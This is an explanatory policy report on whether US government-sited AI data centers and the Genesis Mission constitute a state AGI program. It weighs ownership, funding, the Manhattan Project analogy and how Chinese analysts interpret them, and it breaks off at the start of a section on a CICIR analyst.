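# How China and other countries read US AI computing on government land: a state AGI program or not?

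## Which AI projects has the United States placed on Energy Department and military land?

Since 2025 the United States government has been offering Department of Energy and military land to companies that want to build data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2025 it also launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that links AI, supercomputers, laboratories and government data to speed up scientific research. Officials have compared both efforts to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, and some of the land was once used for that project. This raises the question of whether the government is running a state AGI program, meaning one that it directs, pays for and controls in order to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. A rival government that believed so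 might see a reason to stop the project, by sabotage or worse.

Most of the argument turns on who owns what, and the answer differs a good deal from one project to the next.

### What the Energy Department does

The Energy Department handles energy policy, but it also makes and maintains America's nuclear warheads and funds much of the country's physics research. Both of these other roles go back to the Manhattan Project, whose factories and laboratories passed to a civilian commission after the war and eventually, in 1977, to the new department. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent agency inside the department, now does the warhead work. The Under Secretary for Science, Darío Gil, a former head of research at IBM, oversees civilian research. His office is the largest federal sponsor of basic research in the physical sciences and supports all 17 national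 laboratories, according to the Council on Competitiveness's profile, *Hon. Darío Gil*.

The Energy Department's national laboratories are research centers that it owns, and it hires universities or companies to run all but one of them. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia work on nuclear weapons but also do plenty of ordinary science. Most of the others do open research. Several laboratories have very large supercomputers. Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, mainly serves open science, while El Capitan, at Livermore in California, mainly serves the weapons program. In these cases the government owns the land, the building and the computer, and decides who can use the computer.

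At the newer data centers, a company instead leases the land, raises the money and sells the computing to whomever it likes. "Compute" means the chips, data centers and power used to train and run AI models. "Federally sited compute" is a convenient name for compute on Energy Department or military land, regardless of who owns or controls it.

### From sixteen sites to four

In January 2025, a few days before leaving office, President Biden ordered the Energy and Defense Departments to find at least three sites each for AI data centers. In April, the Energy Department published a list of 16 candidate sites and asked companies what they would want to build there. It aimed to start construction by the end of 2025 and have the data centers running by the end of 2027, according to BIC Magazine's *Department of Energy announces plan for AI data center*. President Trump revoked Biden's order in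 July but continued the effort to find sites.

On July 24, 2025, the Department of Energy picked four of the sixteen sites. *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) lists Idaho National Laboratory, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee and a closed uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky. It cites three of Trump's executive orders as the policy behind the choice. One speeds up federal permits for data centers, another promotes advanced nuclear reactors for national security, and the third is a general order to expand American energy production. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the department was moving to "accelerate the next Manhattan Project". In the same announcement, the department invited private partners to develop the sites.

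Two of the four sites on the list have a chosen developer, but the largest project went to a fifth site, the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in southern Ohio. CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants* notes that Portsmouth was among the original 16.

### Portsmouth

Portsmouth enriched uranium for decades and is now being cleaned up. In March 2026 the government announced a partnership there with SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, and the utility AEP Ohio. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) describes a 10-gigawatt data center with 10 gigawatts of new power generation, nearly all of it gas. (One gigawatt can supply roughly 750,000 homes.) SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is the developer and is to spend $4.2 billion on transmission lines with AEP Ohio. Japan is to put $33.3 billion into the gas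 plants under its 2025 trade deal with the United States.

In August, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had agreed to be the tenant and take about 8 gigawatts, counting only the power that reaches the computing equipment. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI computing hardware. OpenAI said it wanted the capacity for "frontier training" (making its most advanced models) and for serving its customers, and it expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) gives the lease as 10 years, but the joint release from SB Energy (2026) and its partners also gives 20, so 20 is very likely right. Axios found in a securities filing that Nvidia has agreed, on conditions, to guarantee up to $105 billion of the lease and power payments.

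So the company, the models it will train, the building and the guarantee behind the rent are all private. The government supplies some of the land and helped arrange the Japanese money through a trade deal. It may also benefit from the data center, which the Department of Energy said in March "could have dedicated support" for research, including on fusion, quantum computing and national security. That statement describes a possibility, not a contract, but suspicious readers abroad would notice it.

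The first buildings at Portsmouth may not stand on government land. The Department of Energy's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) placed the project on land leased from the department. But Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, found that SB Energy's applications to Ohio's environmental regulator covered just over 1,000 acres of nearby private land that the company had options to buy. OpenAI says the campus will cover both private land and cleaned-up land that the department controls.

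Wright and other officials held a groundbreaking ceremony in March 2026, and SB Energy later planned to start construction in October. On November 18, Pike County (2026) released a summary of terms for public comment. The summary allows for up to 17 data center buildings and still describes construction as "expected to begin in 2026". The county and SB Energy had not yet reached a definitive agreement.

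### The four chosen sites

Paducah, the other former uranium plant, is the furthest along of the four. In July 2026 the department chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus there, and the power company NextEra Energy to build and own 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the investment at more than $100 billion, all of it private, and gives 2031 as the expected completion date for construction. Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the power agreement. The announcement names no AI company as tenant. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reports the department's projection that cleanup of the plant will continue until 2065, which may help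 explain why the department wants another use for the site.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US nuclear weapons agency, is offering land for lease at Savannah River, where the government once made plutonium and tritium for weapons. In July, it announced that it had selected Amentum, an engineering contractor, for talks about a phased lease (NNSA, 2026). Amentum proposes a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of on-site generation, starting with gas and moving to nuclear. The agency stressed that the selection was not a final lease award.

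The Energy Department has paused its plans for data centers at Oak Ridge. In October 2025 it asked for proposals on two parcels, one of 95 acres and one of 150. The second is partly inside the Manhattan Project National Historical Park, on land where the K-25 plant enriched uranium for bombs. Companies submitted proposals, but Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that by August 2026 the department was turning them down for the time being so that it could finish the leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. A spokesman told Pounds that the department had not ruled out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

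Idaho had the first solicitation, in September 2025, and by far the most land, about 44,000 acres. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025), applicants had to build, run and eventually dismantle their facilities entirely at their own expense. They could also offer the department computing as part of a deal, according to Mondaq's *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*. The department expected to announce its choice on December 19, 2025, but it appears not to have announced a developer.

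The table compares these projects with the supercomputers that the government runs for itself.

| Site | Land | Who builds and runs it | Chips and models | Who may use it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Energy Department and private owners | SB Energy, which will own the data center | Nvidia supplies the hardware; OpenAI runs its own models | OpenAI and its customers; possibly federal research | Ceremony held; first capacity due in 2028 |
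| Paducah, Kentucky | Energy Department | Brookfield; NextEra for power | No AI company named | No tenant named | Developer chosen; completion due in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Energy Department (NNSA) | Amentum, if talks succeed | No AI company named | No tenant named | Lease talks |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Energy Department | The successful applicant | The applicant's choice | The applicant's customers; possibly the department | Apparently no developer yet |
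| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Energy Department | Nobody | None | Nobody | Proposals turned down for now |
| National laboratory supercomputers | Energy Department | The laboratories | Government machines, varied models | Laboratory staff and approved researchers | Running |

Going by these dates, none of the siting program's leased data centers will be working before 2028, so they will all miss the 2027 target.

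### Air Force and Army land

In the same July 2025 order on permits, Trump directed the Secretary of Defense to find suitable sites on military bases and lease them through competition. A long-standing federal law lets the armed services lease out land they do not currently need at fair market value and take the rent in cash or in kind, for example as repairs to the base.

In October 2025, the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres at five bases: Arnold in Tennessee, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Edwards in California, Robins in Georgia and Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. The Air Force would keep the land. A company would pay for the data center, own it and choose what runs on it, as at the Paducah and Idaho sites. The law and the order behind the offer also apply to Army posts.

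Under a lease of this kind, a data center on an air base is a commercial facility on Air Force land, though it can look like a military one in a satellite photograph or a headline. It would serve the Air Force only if the Air Force separately bought computing time, which it could equally well do at a data center off the base.

### The Genesis Mission

These leases are separate from the Genesis Mission, though commentators often treat them as part of it. The office that cleans up old nuclear sites handles Portsmouth and Paducah, the nuclear energy office handles Idaho, and the NNSA handles Savannah River, while Gil's science office runs Genesis. The NNSA announced the Savannah River selection eight months after Genesis began, but it justified the project by the same three executive orders that the department had cited a year earlier, all of which predate Genesis. The leases and Genesis do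 share some companies, OpenAI and Nvidia, and some language about winning an AI race.

Trump created the mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order's central requirement is a shared computing system called the American Science and Security Platform. It is meant to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud computing, federal scientific datasets, AI models trained for particular sciences, and laboratories where robots run experiments. The plan is for researchers to train models on the government's data, for AI agents to use those models to propose and test hypotheses, and for the results to become new data for further training.

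The order also set deadlines, all subject to funding from Congress, a standard condition that has since proved important. Within 60 days, the Secretary of Energy had to list at least 20 scientific challenges for the mission. An inventory of available computing was due at 90 days and a plan for data and models at 120. At 270 days, in August 2026, the department was to try to show the platform working on at least one of the challenges.

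The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* gives the official goal as doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Its examples include fusion reactors, the power grid, dark matter and new quantum algorithms. Under national security, it lists substitutes for scarce materials, faster manufacturing, and alloys and composites for defense. It also calls the mission a proving ground for the next generation of AI and says the platform will produce data "to train advanced AI models". The plan therefore includes building AI, though the stated purpose of the AI is to do science.

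Ownership is mixed here too. The government owns the laboratories, their supercomputers and much of the data, while companies own many of the models and some of the computing, and lend or donate access. The Department of Energy lists Nvidia, OpenAI, IBM, Microsoft, AMD, Amazon's cloud business, Google and Oracle among its collaborators, and intends to open parts of the platform to qualified outside researchers and companies. Gil told Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, that a wider consortium had grown from about 40 organizations in July 2026 to around 70 in November.

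Gil told Axios that the mission had drawn over 5,000 proposals from scientists, about two and a half times as many as the department's next largest call (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). By July 2026 the mission covered 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*), and by October it covered 297. Most of these projects address separate scientific problems, so the mission is organized very differently from a program to build a single machine.

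### How much of the money is new

The figure given for Genesis is more than $5 billion, which Wilkinson attributes to commitments from around 15 federal agencies. This is the sum of what agencies have said they will devote to the mission, not money that Congress voted for it. Agencies can normally commit only money they already have or hope to get, so much of the total is probably research funding that would have existed anyway and now carries the Genesis label. It is hard to say how much, because the total is not split into new and existing funds. In an interview with Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed reports that the science office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

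Wilkinson says companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models, and tokens (the units of text AI companies use to measure usage of their models). Because the contribution is mostly in kind, its dollar value presumably depends on the prices the companies set. In July the department had announced more than $800 million in partner commitments, so either the promises tripled in four months or the two figures cover different things.

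Congressional appropriations are the clearest test of new money, and the Genesis mission has struggled to win them. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027, and both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft from November would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. The two amounts don't cover quite the same thing, but the Senate figure is well under half the request. The private investment planned at Paducah alone is about twenty times the total that federal agencies have committed to Genesis.

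At the one-year mark, Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was making good progress but that "we are limited by funding". Gil called it "a decade-long endeavor" that could not reach its intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own, and had told Axios in June that it also needed a bipartisan law to survive political change. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed the 2027 budget, and the department and its laboratories were running on 2026 funding levels under a stopgap that expires on December 11.

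## Do these projects amount to a state AGI program?

The Manhattan Project reading is the belief that the federal AI projects together make up a militarized state program to build AGI, much as the Army's wartime program built the bomb. Much of the evidence for it is talk, including statements by American officials, but Genesis also includes actual nuclear weapons work.

### What American officials have said

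The best-known line comes from Trump's order creating Genesis, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). It describes America as in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It also promises a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization" and lists "national security sites" among the mission's resources. Even a foreign analyst with no hostility toward the United States could find this language alarming.

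Energy Secretary Chris Wright had by then been comparing AI to the Manhattan Project for nine months. On February 28, 2025, at a press conference near Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Frontier supercomputer, he called for a "Manhattan Project 2", according to the lab's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. The same day he helped launch a session for more than 1,000 department scientists and OpenAI employees. "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," he said in a statement issued with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and two members of Congress (the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025)). The Los Alamos Daily Post's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As 'The Next Manhattan Project'* reported that he told reporters at Los Alamos, where the first atomic bombs were designed, that AI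 was "the next Manhattan Project" and put defense first among the fields it would change.

In a post quoted in The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*, he applied the comparison to "the AI race", which includes every American company and laboratory working on AI and has no director or budget. McKenzie (2025) noted in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* that members of the administration also likened the scale of Genesis to the Apollo program, a civilian project that NASA ran publicly, with live television coverage. People who use both comparisons in the same week probably mean that the work is big and urgent. They could still be describing a real program, but the comparisons alone don't show that.

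In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, explicitly proposed a state AGI program. It urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Washington Times (2024) reported that this was the panel's top recommendation, and the trade publication MeriTalk reported that it was listed first of 32. The recommendation also called for the Pentagon to secure national priority for the project.

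The commission can only advise, and Congress has not created the program. The recommendation is still useful for comparison because it shows what an official US document looks like when the goal is a race to AGI. Trump's order, issued a year later, kept the Manhattan Project comparison but never mentions AGI.

### "Super Intelligence"

The vocabulary became more alarming in September 2026, when Trump ordered all federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. In the AI field, superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. The Department of Energy rewrote its web pages accordingly, and its page on Genesis now describes laboratories and companies uniting to "harness Super Intelligence (SI)" for energy,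 science and national security. In machine translation, this reads like an announcement that the department in charge of US nuclear warheads is working with superhuman AI.

The Department of Energy defines Super Intelligence (SI) much more modestly than the name suggests. On another page, it describes SI as a "broad technology area" covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which would include a spam filter. The department says there that it has been laying the foundations of SI since the 1960s. The page also still refers to "AI testbeds" and a "global AI race", apparently because someone missed these uses of the old term when replacing it.

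Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Terrill (2026) notes in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate, and Giella found in December that some agencies were still writing "AI". The renaming is therefore almost no evidence of a program, but it could still cause a lot of misunderstanding because people abroad will mostly see the label without the definition.

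### The weapons work in Genesis

The nuclear tasks are harder to dismiss. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* lists 26 problems, of which seven focus on nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*.

Three of the seven are fairly clearly defensive. They would use AI to detect and respond to a nuclear or radiological attack, to trace radioactive material to whoever made it, and to spot smuggling or secret weapons work in satellite images and other data. The other four concern the American arsenal. AI would search the department's archive of weapons tests and classified experiments, along with unclassified nuclear research, some of which is still on film or in handwritten notes. It would schedule and steer experiments at places such as the Los Alamos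 facility that takes X-ray movies of imploding mock materials. It would also help with safety planning at hazardous weapons plants and speed up the handoff from warhead designers to the people who build the warheads.

The department's list has an eighth entry with a military title, on materials for "strategic deterrence". If it belongs with the four, about a fifth of the challenges concern making or maintaining nuclear weapons.

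Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, told Scientific American that nobody in the government was proposing to let AI launch the weapons, and called AI "just another way of doing computers". That seems right, though limited. The weapons laboratories have simulated warheads on the world's fastest computers for decades, and a rival that has tolerated this would presumably tolerate better software. Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who used to work at Livermore, pointed out that much of the rest of the list is dual use, with both civilian and military applications. Particle accelerators, for example, can also help show how particles behave inside a weapon.

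So Genesis is partly military, and any account of it as pure science is wrong. But a program can use AI for weapons work without trying to build AGI, and none of these tasks requires a machine that matches people at nearly all mental work. The civilian challenges come closer to AGI research than the weapons work does. The biotechnology entry is meant to improve AI's ability to "reason about long causal chains under uncertainty", the minerals entry calls for AI that can "reason scientifically", and two others deal with microelectronics and data centers.

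### A general's proposal

The Army has no command role in Genesis. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the Army should find a role in a wider national effort. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS wrote it with Jake Kwon, a serving major general who directs strategic operations at Army headquarters. Because of Kwon's position, foreign readers will not dismiss the essay as idle speculation.

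Kwon and Jensen start from the 1940s, when Army engineers bought land, awarded contracts, supplied power and water, and built whole towns in under two years. A counterintelligence branch under Major John Lansdale watched the sites and cleared the workers. For AI, they suggest that reserve and National Guard units could help build data centers in short surges, and that teams of counterintelligence agents, data scientists and cyber specialists could help companies keep spies out. They also mention proposals to put data centers and their power supply on Army bases to help generate "algorithmic combat power".

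They also want these teams to manage "adversary perceptions" to avoid speeding up an arms race. That aim is sensible, but a general's essay calling for a second Manhattan Project may not help achieve it.

The essay presents the Army's role in a second Manhattan Project as a future one, which suggests that the Army does not have that role yet. It also acknowledges that much of the construction will be commercial and that AI depends more on a network of firms than on secluded scientists.

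### Seven criteria

Talk and proposals are limited evidence, so it helps to check these projects for the features that made the Manhattan Project a state program. Seven can be checked: the goal, who paid, who owned the results, who gave the orders, how secret it was, who worked on it, and how much of the nation's capacity it used. For AI, that capacity is compute, and the nearest equivalent in the 1940s was enriched uranium and plutonium for bombs.

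| Criterion | Manhattan Project | Genesis Mission | Leased data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An atomic bomb, at first to beat Germany to it | Faster research on 26 challenges, some of them military | Commercial computing; OpenAI also wants to build AGI |
| Funding | About $2 billion by the end of the war, federal | Over $5 billion in agency commitments; $2.5 billion promised by companies, mostly in kind | Private, plus Japanese money for gas plants at Portsmouth |
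| Ownership | The government owned the plants and the product | The government owns the laboratories and much of the data; companies own many of the models | Companies own the buildings, chips and models |
| Command | An Army general | The Energy Secretary and the president's science adviser | Company executives |
| Secrecy | Extreme; most of Congress did not know | Mostly open; classified for weapons work | Ordinary business secrecy; public permits |
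| Staff | Roughly 125,000 at the peak, many in closed towns | Scientists at their own laboratories, universities and firms | Company employees and contractors |
| Share of national capacity | Practically all bomb material | Small; no sound figure for compute | None running yet |

The first four rows matter most because they match the definition of a state AGI program. The last three are only possible signs of one, since a state could build AGI openly or run a secret program for another purpose.

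Genesis meets the tests of central command and federal funding reasonably well. The order puts the Energy Secretary in charge of carrying out the mission and the science adviser in charge of general leadership. It gives the Defense Department no role by name. Genesis is also more open than the Manhattan Project, which was run in secret. The order calls for annual reports that cover publications and student training, and it directs the science adviser to look for chances to collaborate with scientists abroad. Genesis fails the test of having AGI as its goal, or at least nobody has stated that goal. A program could reach AGI without naming it, and the order calls for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. But with its current funding, Genesis would get there long after the AI companies.

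OpenAI has said since its founding that it means to build AGI, and it wants to use Portsmouth, one of the leased sites, to train its most advanced models. This project is therefore aimed at AGI and partly on federal land, but the government does not own it, run it or pay for most of it.

A federal program includes weapons work, and a company is trying to build AGI on old nuclear land. The Manhattan Project reading seems to go wrong in treating them as one organization, because no public evidence shows that anyone has combined them.

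Some Americans who want a race to AGI complain that these projects fall short of a state AGI program. The Hamiltonian Journal, published by the Alexander Hamilton Society, a foreign policy group, welcomes Genesis as a sign that the administration understands the importance of AGI, but objects that Genesis is by design a "government-lab scientific platform" with no way to bring in the companies' ability to build at scale. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* argues that the race to AGI lacks the central direction the government gave to the atomic bomb and the moon landing. Hawks like these would have good reason to notice a state AGI program if Washington had one. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI*, which is hostile to Genesis, also describes something other than a state AGI program. It attacks Genesis as "industrial policy with national security branding",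 a way of steering public resources to favored companies.

### The money

The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in its most expensive year, according to a 2009 comparison by the Congressional Research Service. US GDP in 2026 is roughly $32 trillion, so the same share would be about $128 billion a year.

Federal agencies have committed about $5 billion to Genesis. If they spent it all in a single year, and all of it were new money, it would equal 0.016% of GDP, or one twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's peak share. Adding the $2.5 billion that companies have promised would raise the figure only to 0.023%. The Senate's draft budget includes about $468 million, or roughly 0.0015% of GDP, and the Manhattan Project's peak share was more than 250 times that.

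Private spending is far larger. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors to expect combined capital spending of around $500 billion for the year. That is about 1.6% of US GDP, which is four times the Manhattan Project's peak share, and a hundred times the whole Genesis commitment. The figure is only a rough guide to private spending on AI in the United States, because it includes warehouses and buildings in other countries and leaves out Microsoft, Oracle and the AI companies themselves. Even if only half of it went to AI in the United States, the three companies would be spending twice the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP.

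The state is a minor investor in the US AI effort, which suggests that it does not run it. The Manhattan Project comparison fits better on scale. America as a whole is putting a wartime share of its economy into AI, so Wright has a point about the size of the race, and a rival may care less about whose money it is than about what it buys.

### How much of the country's compute is on federal land?

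There is no reliable figure for the federal share of US AI computing, because companies do not publish full counts of their chips and no agency keeps a public register of AI data centers by landowner. Power use allows a rough comparison. According to the Top500 ranking, the three fastest laboratory supercomputers, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, together draw a little over 90 megawatts at full load. OpenAI alone put its 2025 computing capacity at about 1.9 gigawatts, some twenty times as much. The laboratories have been adding newer Nvidia machines, and the companies have been growing too. The federal share is probably in the low single digits of percent, but that is a guess from a few known machines, not a measurement.

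The share could rise steeply. If Portsmouth reaches OpenAI's 8 gigawatts and Paducah its planned 1.8, the two campuses will use about a hundred times the power of those three supercomputers. Some of Portsmouth would be on private land, but the total for "AI compute on nuclear weapons sites" would still jump around 2030, without the government owning any more chips. Anyone who measures state control by location would then see a huge buildup, though the change would mainly be in whose land the computers are on.

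### Gibbons and Tooze against the analogy

In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024), written before any of these projects began, former deputy energy secretary Daniel Poneman accepted that there was a race and that AGI might change the security environment as much as the atomic bomb had. But he thought it was too late for governments to monopolize the technology, writing that "the cat is out of the bag".

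In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch. Rebecca Gibbons (2026), who studies nuclear weapons policy, compares this power in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* with that of company heads such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who decide when to release AI models that could eventually harm millions of people. Unlike a warhead, which does its damage when the president uses it, a released model does harm later, when someone misuses it, perhaps to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison helpful where it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Her larger complaint is that nuclear analogies are misdirecting policy when the government needs time and space to deal with AI's actual threats.

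Her point about company heads bears on the command row of the table. In 1945 the scientists had no say over whether the bomb would be used, and some petitioned unsuccessfully against using it on Japan without warning. An AI company's chief executive can decide to release a model. A rival government might find this private control more frightening than a state program, since there is no obvious person in Washington to bargain with.

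Adam Tooze, an economic historian at Columbia University, argues in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (2026) that AI differs from the Manhattan Project in its "political economy", meaning who pays for the work and who owns it. He makes the case in a Financial Times column, which the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan ran in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (2026) ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"). Washington spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Contractors took a large part of that, but the state set the direction, and the Manhattan Project was the model case of technocrats running industrial policy. AI, by contrast, developed inside private firms, out of the technical and commercial logic of search engines and advertising. The firms first paid for it from their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as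 the race to AGI became more expensive.

Tooze also passes on a colleague's remark that canceling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Whether a government could cancel a project without such a crash is a good test of who is in charge of it. Roosevelt could have stopped the bomb with an order, and few people outside the project would have noticed. A president who stopped the AI buildout would have to contend with shareholders, lenders and pension funds.

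Tooze objects that the Manhattan Project analogy is too comforting, because Americans remember the project as ending in victory and responsible management. He thinks the present is darker. A reader in Beijing could therefore accept his whole argument, give up the Manhattan Project reading, and be no less worried. Caixin published the column in Chinese, as *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的"曼哈顿计划"*, six days after it appeared in English.

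Tooze's argument from origins has a weakness, because a technology's origins are rather poor evidence of who will control it once a government decides that it matters. Nuclear fission did not start as a state project either. Chemists at a research institute in Berlin discovered it in December 1938, and university physicists did much of the early American work before the Army took over in the summer of 1942.

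### Could the government take over later?

The best reply to the arguments above is that private ownership does little to settle whether these projects amount to a state program. Companies own and run the machines, but Washington could take over their work, along with the chips, staff and trained models, if it came to see AGI as decisive for national security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the government would be drawn into running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. On this view, a rival that waited for an official takeover before responding would be too late.

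The government has some of the tools for a state AGI program. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president require companies to put defense orders ahead of other customers. The China commission wanted this kind of priority for the AGI program it proposed, but it falls well short of ownership. Seizing companies outright is harder. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to head off a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without Congress. Congress could grant that power, and might do so quickly in an emergency.

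A state AGI program would need researchers as well as buildings. An AI company's value lies partly in a few thousand researchers who could resign, and the government can't easily order them to stay. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project willingly in the 1940s because they believed they were racing Hitler. Whether AI researchers would do the same would depend on how they saw the threat and the government asking them.

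People are still calling for the government to take over AI companies, which they would not need to do if it had already happened. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) describes AI as a dangerous enterprise that is "embedding itself within the Security State" and urges the left to push for nationalizing the companies.

The reply is a good one, but it applies to private land too. If the government can take over private compute, it can take over a data center on a private lot in Texas almost as easily as one at Paducah. A federal site might make a takeover a little quicker, because it has fences and guards and its landlord also regulates secret information, but the legal and human obstacles would be the same. A rival who fears a takeover should therefore watch the whole American AI industry, because it can learn very little from the siting program about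 whether one is coming.

### What would show that one had begun?

The clearest sign of a state AGI program would be an executive order, law or budget document that named AGI as something the government intended to build. The China commission's text shows that an American document can state such a goal plainly. The goal would have to be AGI in the ordinary sense, so a new "Super Intelligence" office would not count unless its work was aimed at that.

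Genesis would also need tens of billions of dollars a year in appropriations before the comparison with the Manhattan Project made much sense. The government could hide some of that spending in classified budgets, but not the chips and power stations it bought. The Manhattan Project hid its factories in rural Tennessee and Washington State. A modern equivalent would need gigawatts of electricity and very large orders from Nvidia, so suppliers, utilities and anyone with commercial satellite images would see signs of it.

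Changes in control might be less visible. For example, the government could give a federal official authority over which models a company trains and when it may release them, own a leading model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), or sign a contract that lets it take a company's data center for its own use. Defense contracts for finished AI products and soldiers guarding a site's fence do not give the government this kind of control.

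A drop in published research can also be evidence of a secret state program. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin, correctly, that they must be working on a bomb. AI companies already publish less than they used to, mostly for commercial reasons, so fewer papers would mean little by itself. It would mean more if leading researchers left several companies at about the same time for jobs they could not discuss, or if a company finished a much stronger model and did not sell it to anyone.

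At Portsmouth, a simpler test is who the tenant is. If the federal government took over OpenAI's lease or reserved most of the capacity for itself, the largest AI campus on Energy Department land would become a government computing center, even if officials called it something else.

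## How do Chinese analysts read the Genesis Mission?

An analyst in Beijing could run most of these checks from public documents, but Chinese writers on Genesis mostly ask instead whether it will help the United States outcompete China in science and whether China should copy it. Searches in Chinese for the mission's name and for "AI Manhattan Project", and a review of English texts by Chinese authors, turned up eleven items published between December 2025 and October 2026. All eleven treat Genesis as a program to speed up research. None presents it as an attempt to build AGI or makes its nuclear weapons work the main subject.

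### How far to trust a Chinese source

The Communist Party decides what Chinese media may publish, so even commercial websites stay within its limits. Sources still differ a good deal in how close they are to the state and whom they write for.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a large think tank in Beijing that foreign specialists widely regard as part of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. A CICIR director is unlikely to publish a view of an American national program that the ministry would object to. CICIR's public work is therefore a good guide to what people are allowed to say in Beijing, but a weaker guide to what the ministry believes, because Chinese institutes send their more sensitive analysis to leaders in internal reports. If anyone at CICIR has concluded that Genesis hides a secret AGI program, they probably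 said so in an internal report.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences is the state's main research organization and answers to the cabinet. Its National Science Library follows foreign science policy, so a study from the library may well reach the officials who plan China's research. But the library's staff are information specialists, so they naturally look for lessons about organizing science.

Newspapers and websites need more care. The South China Morning Post is an English-language Hong Kong paper owned by the technology company Alibaba, and its signed columns express only their authors' views. Huxiu is a technology site with a commercial incentive to run strong headlines. It reposts many articles from elsewhere, with a notice that the opinions are the author's own, so the original publisher matters more than Huxiu itself. Some of its pieces on American science come from Guancha, a nationalist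 news site in Shanghai.

A Chinese official scholar who writes in English is usually addressing foreigners, and may want to persuade them that export controls have failed or that China is not worried. Analysts writing in Chinese are less diplomatic, but they can have other motives. For example, a Chinese scientist who describes the billions America is spending on AI for science is often asking Beijing to do the same.

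### Li Yan: a rallying point

The nearest thing to an official reading comes from Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity studies. *America's Genesis Mission* (Li, 2025) responded to Trump's order sixteen days after he signed it. The essay appeared on China-US Focus, a Hong Kong foundation's website for promoting better relations between the two countries.

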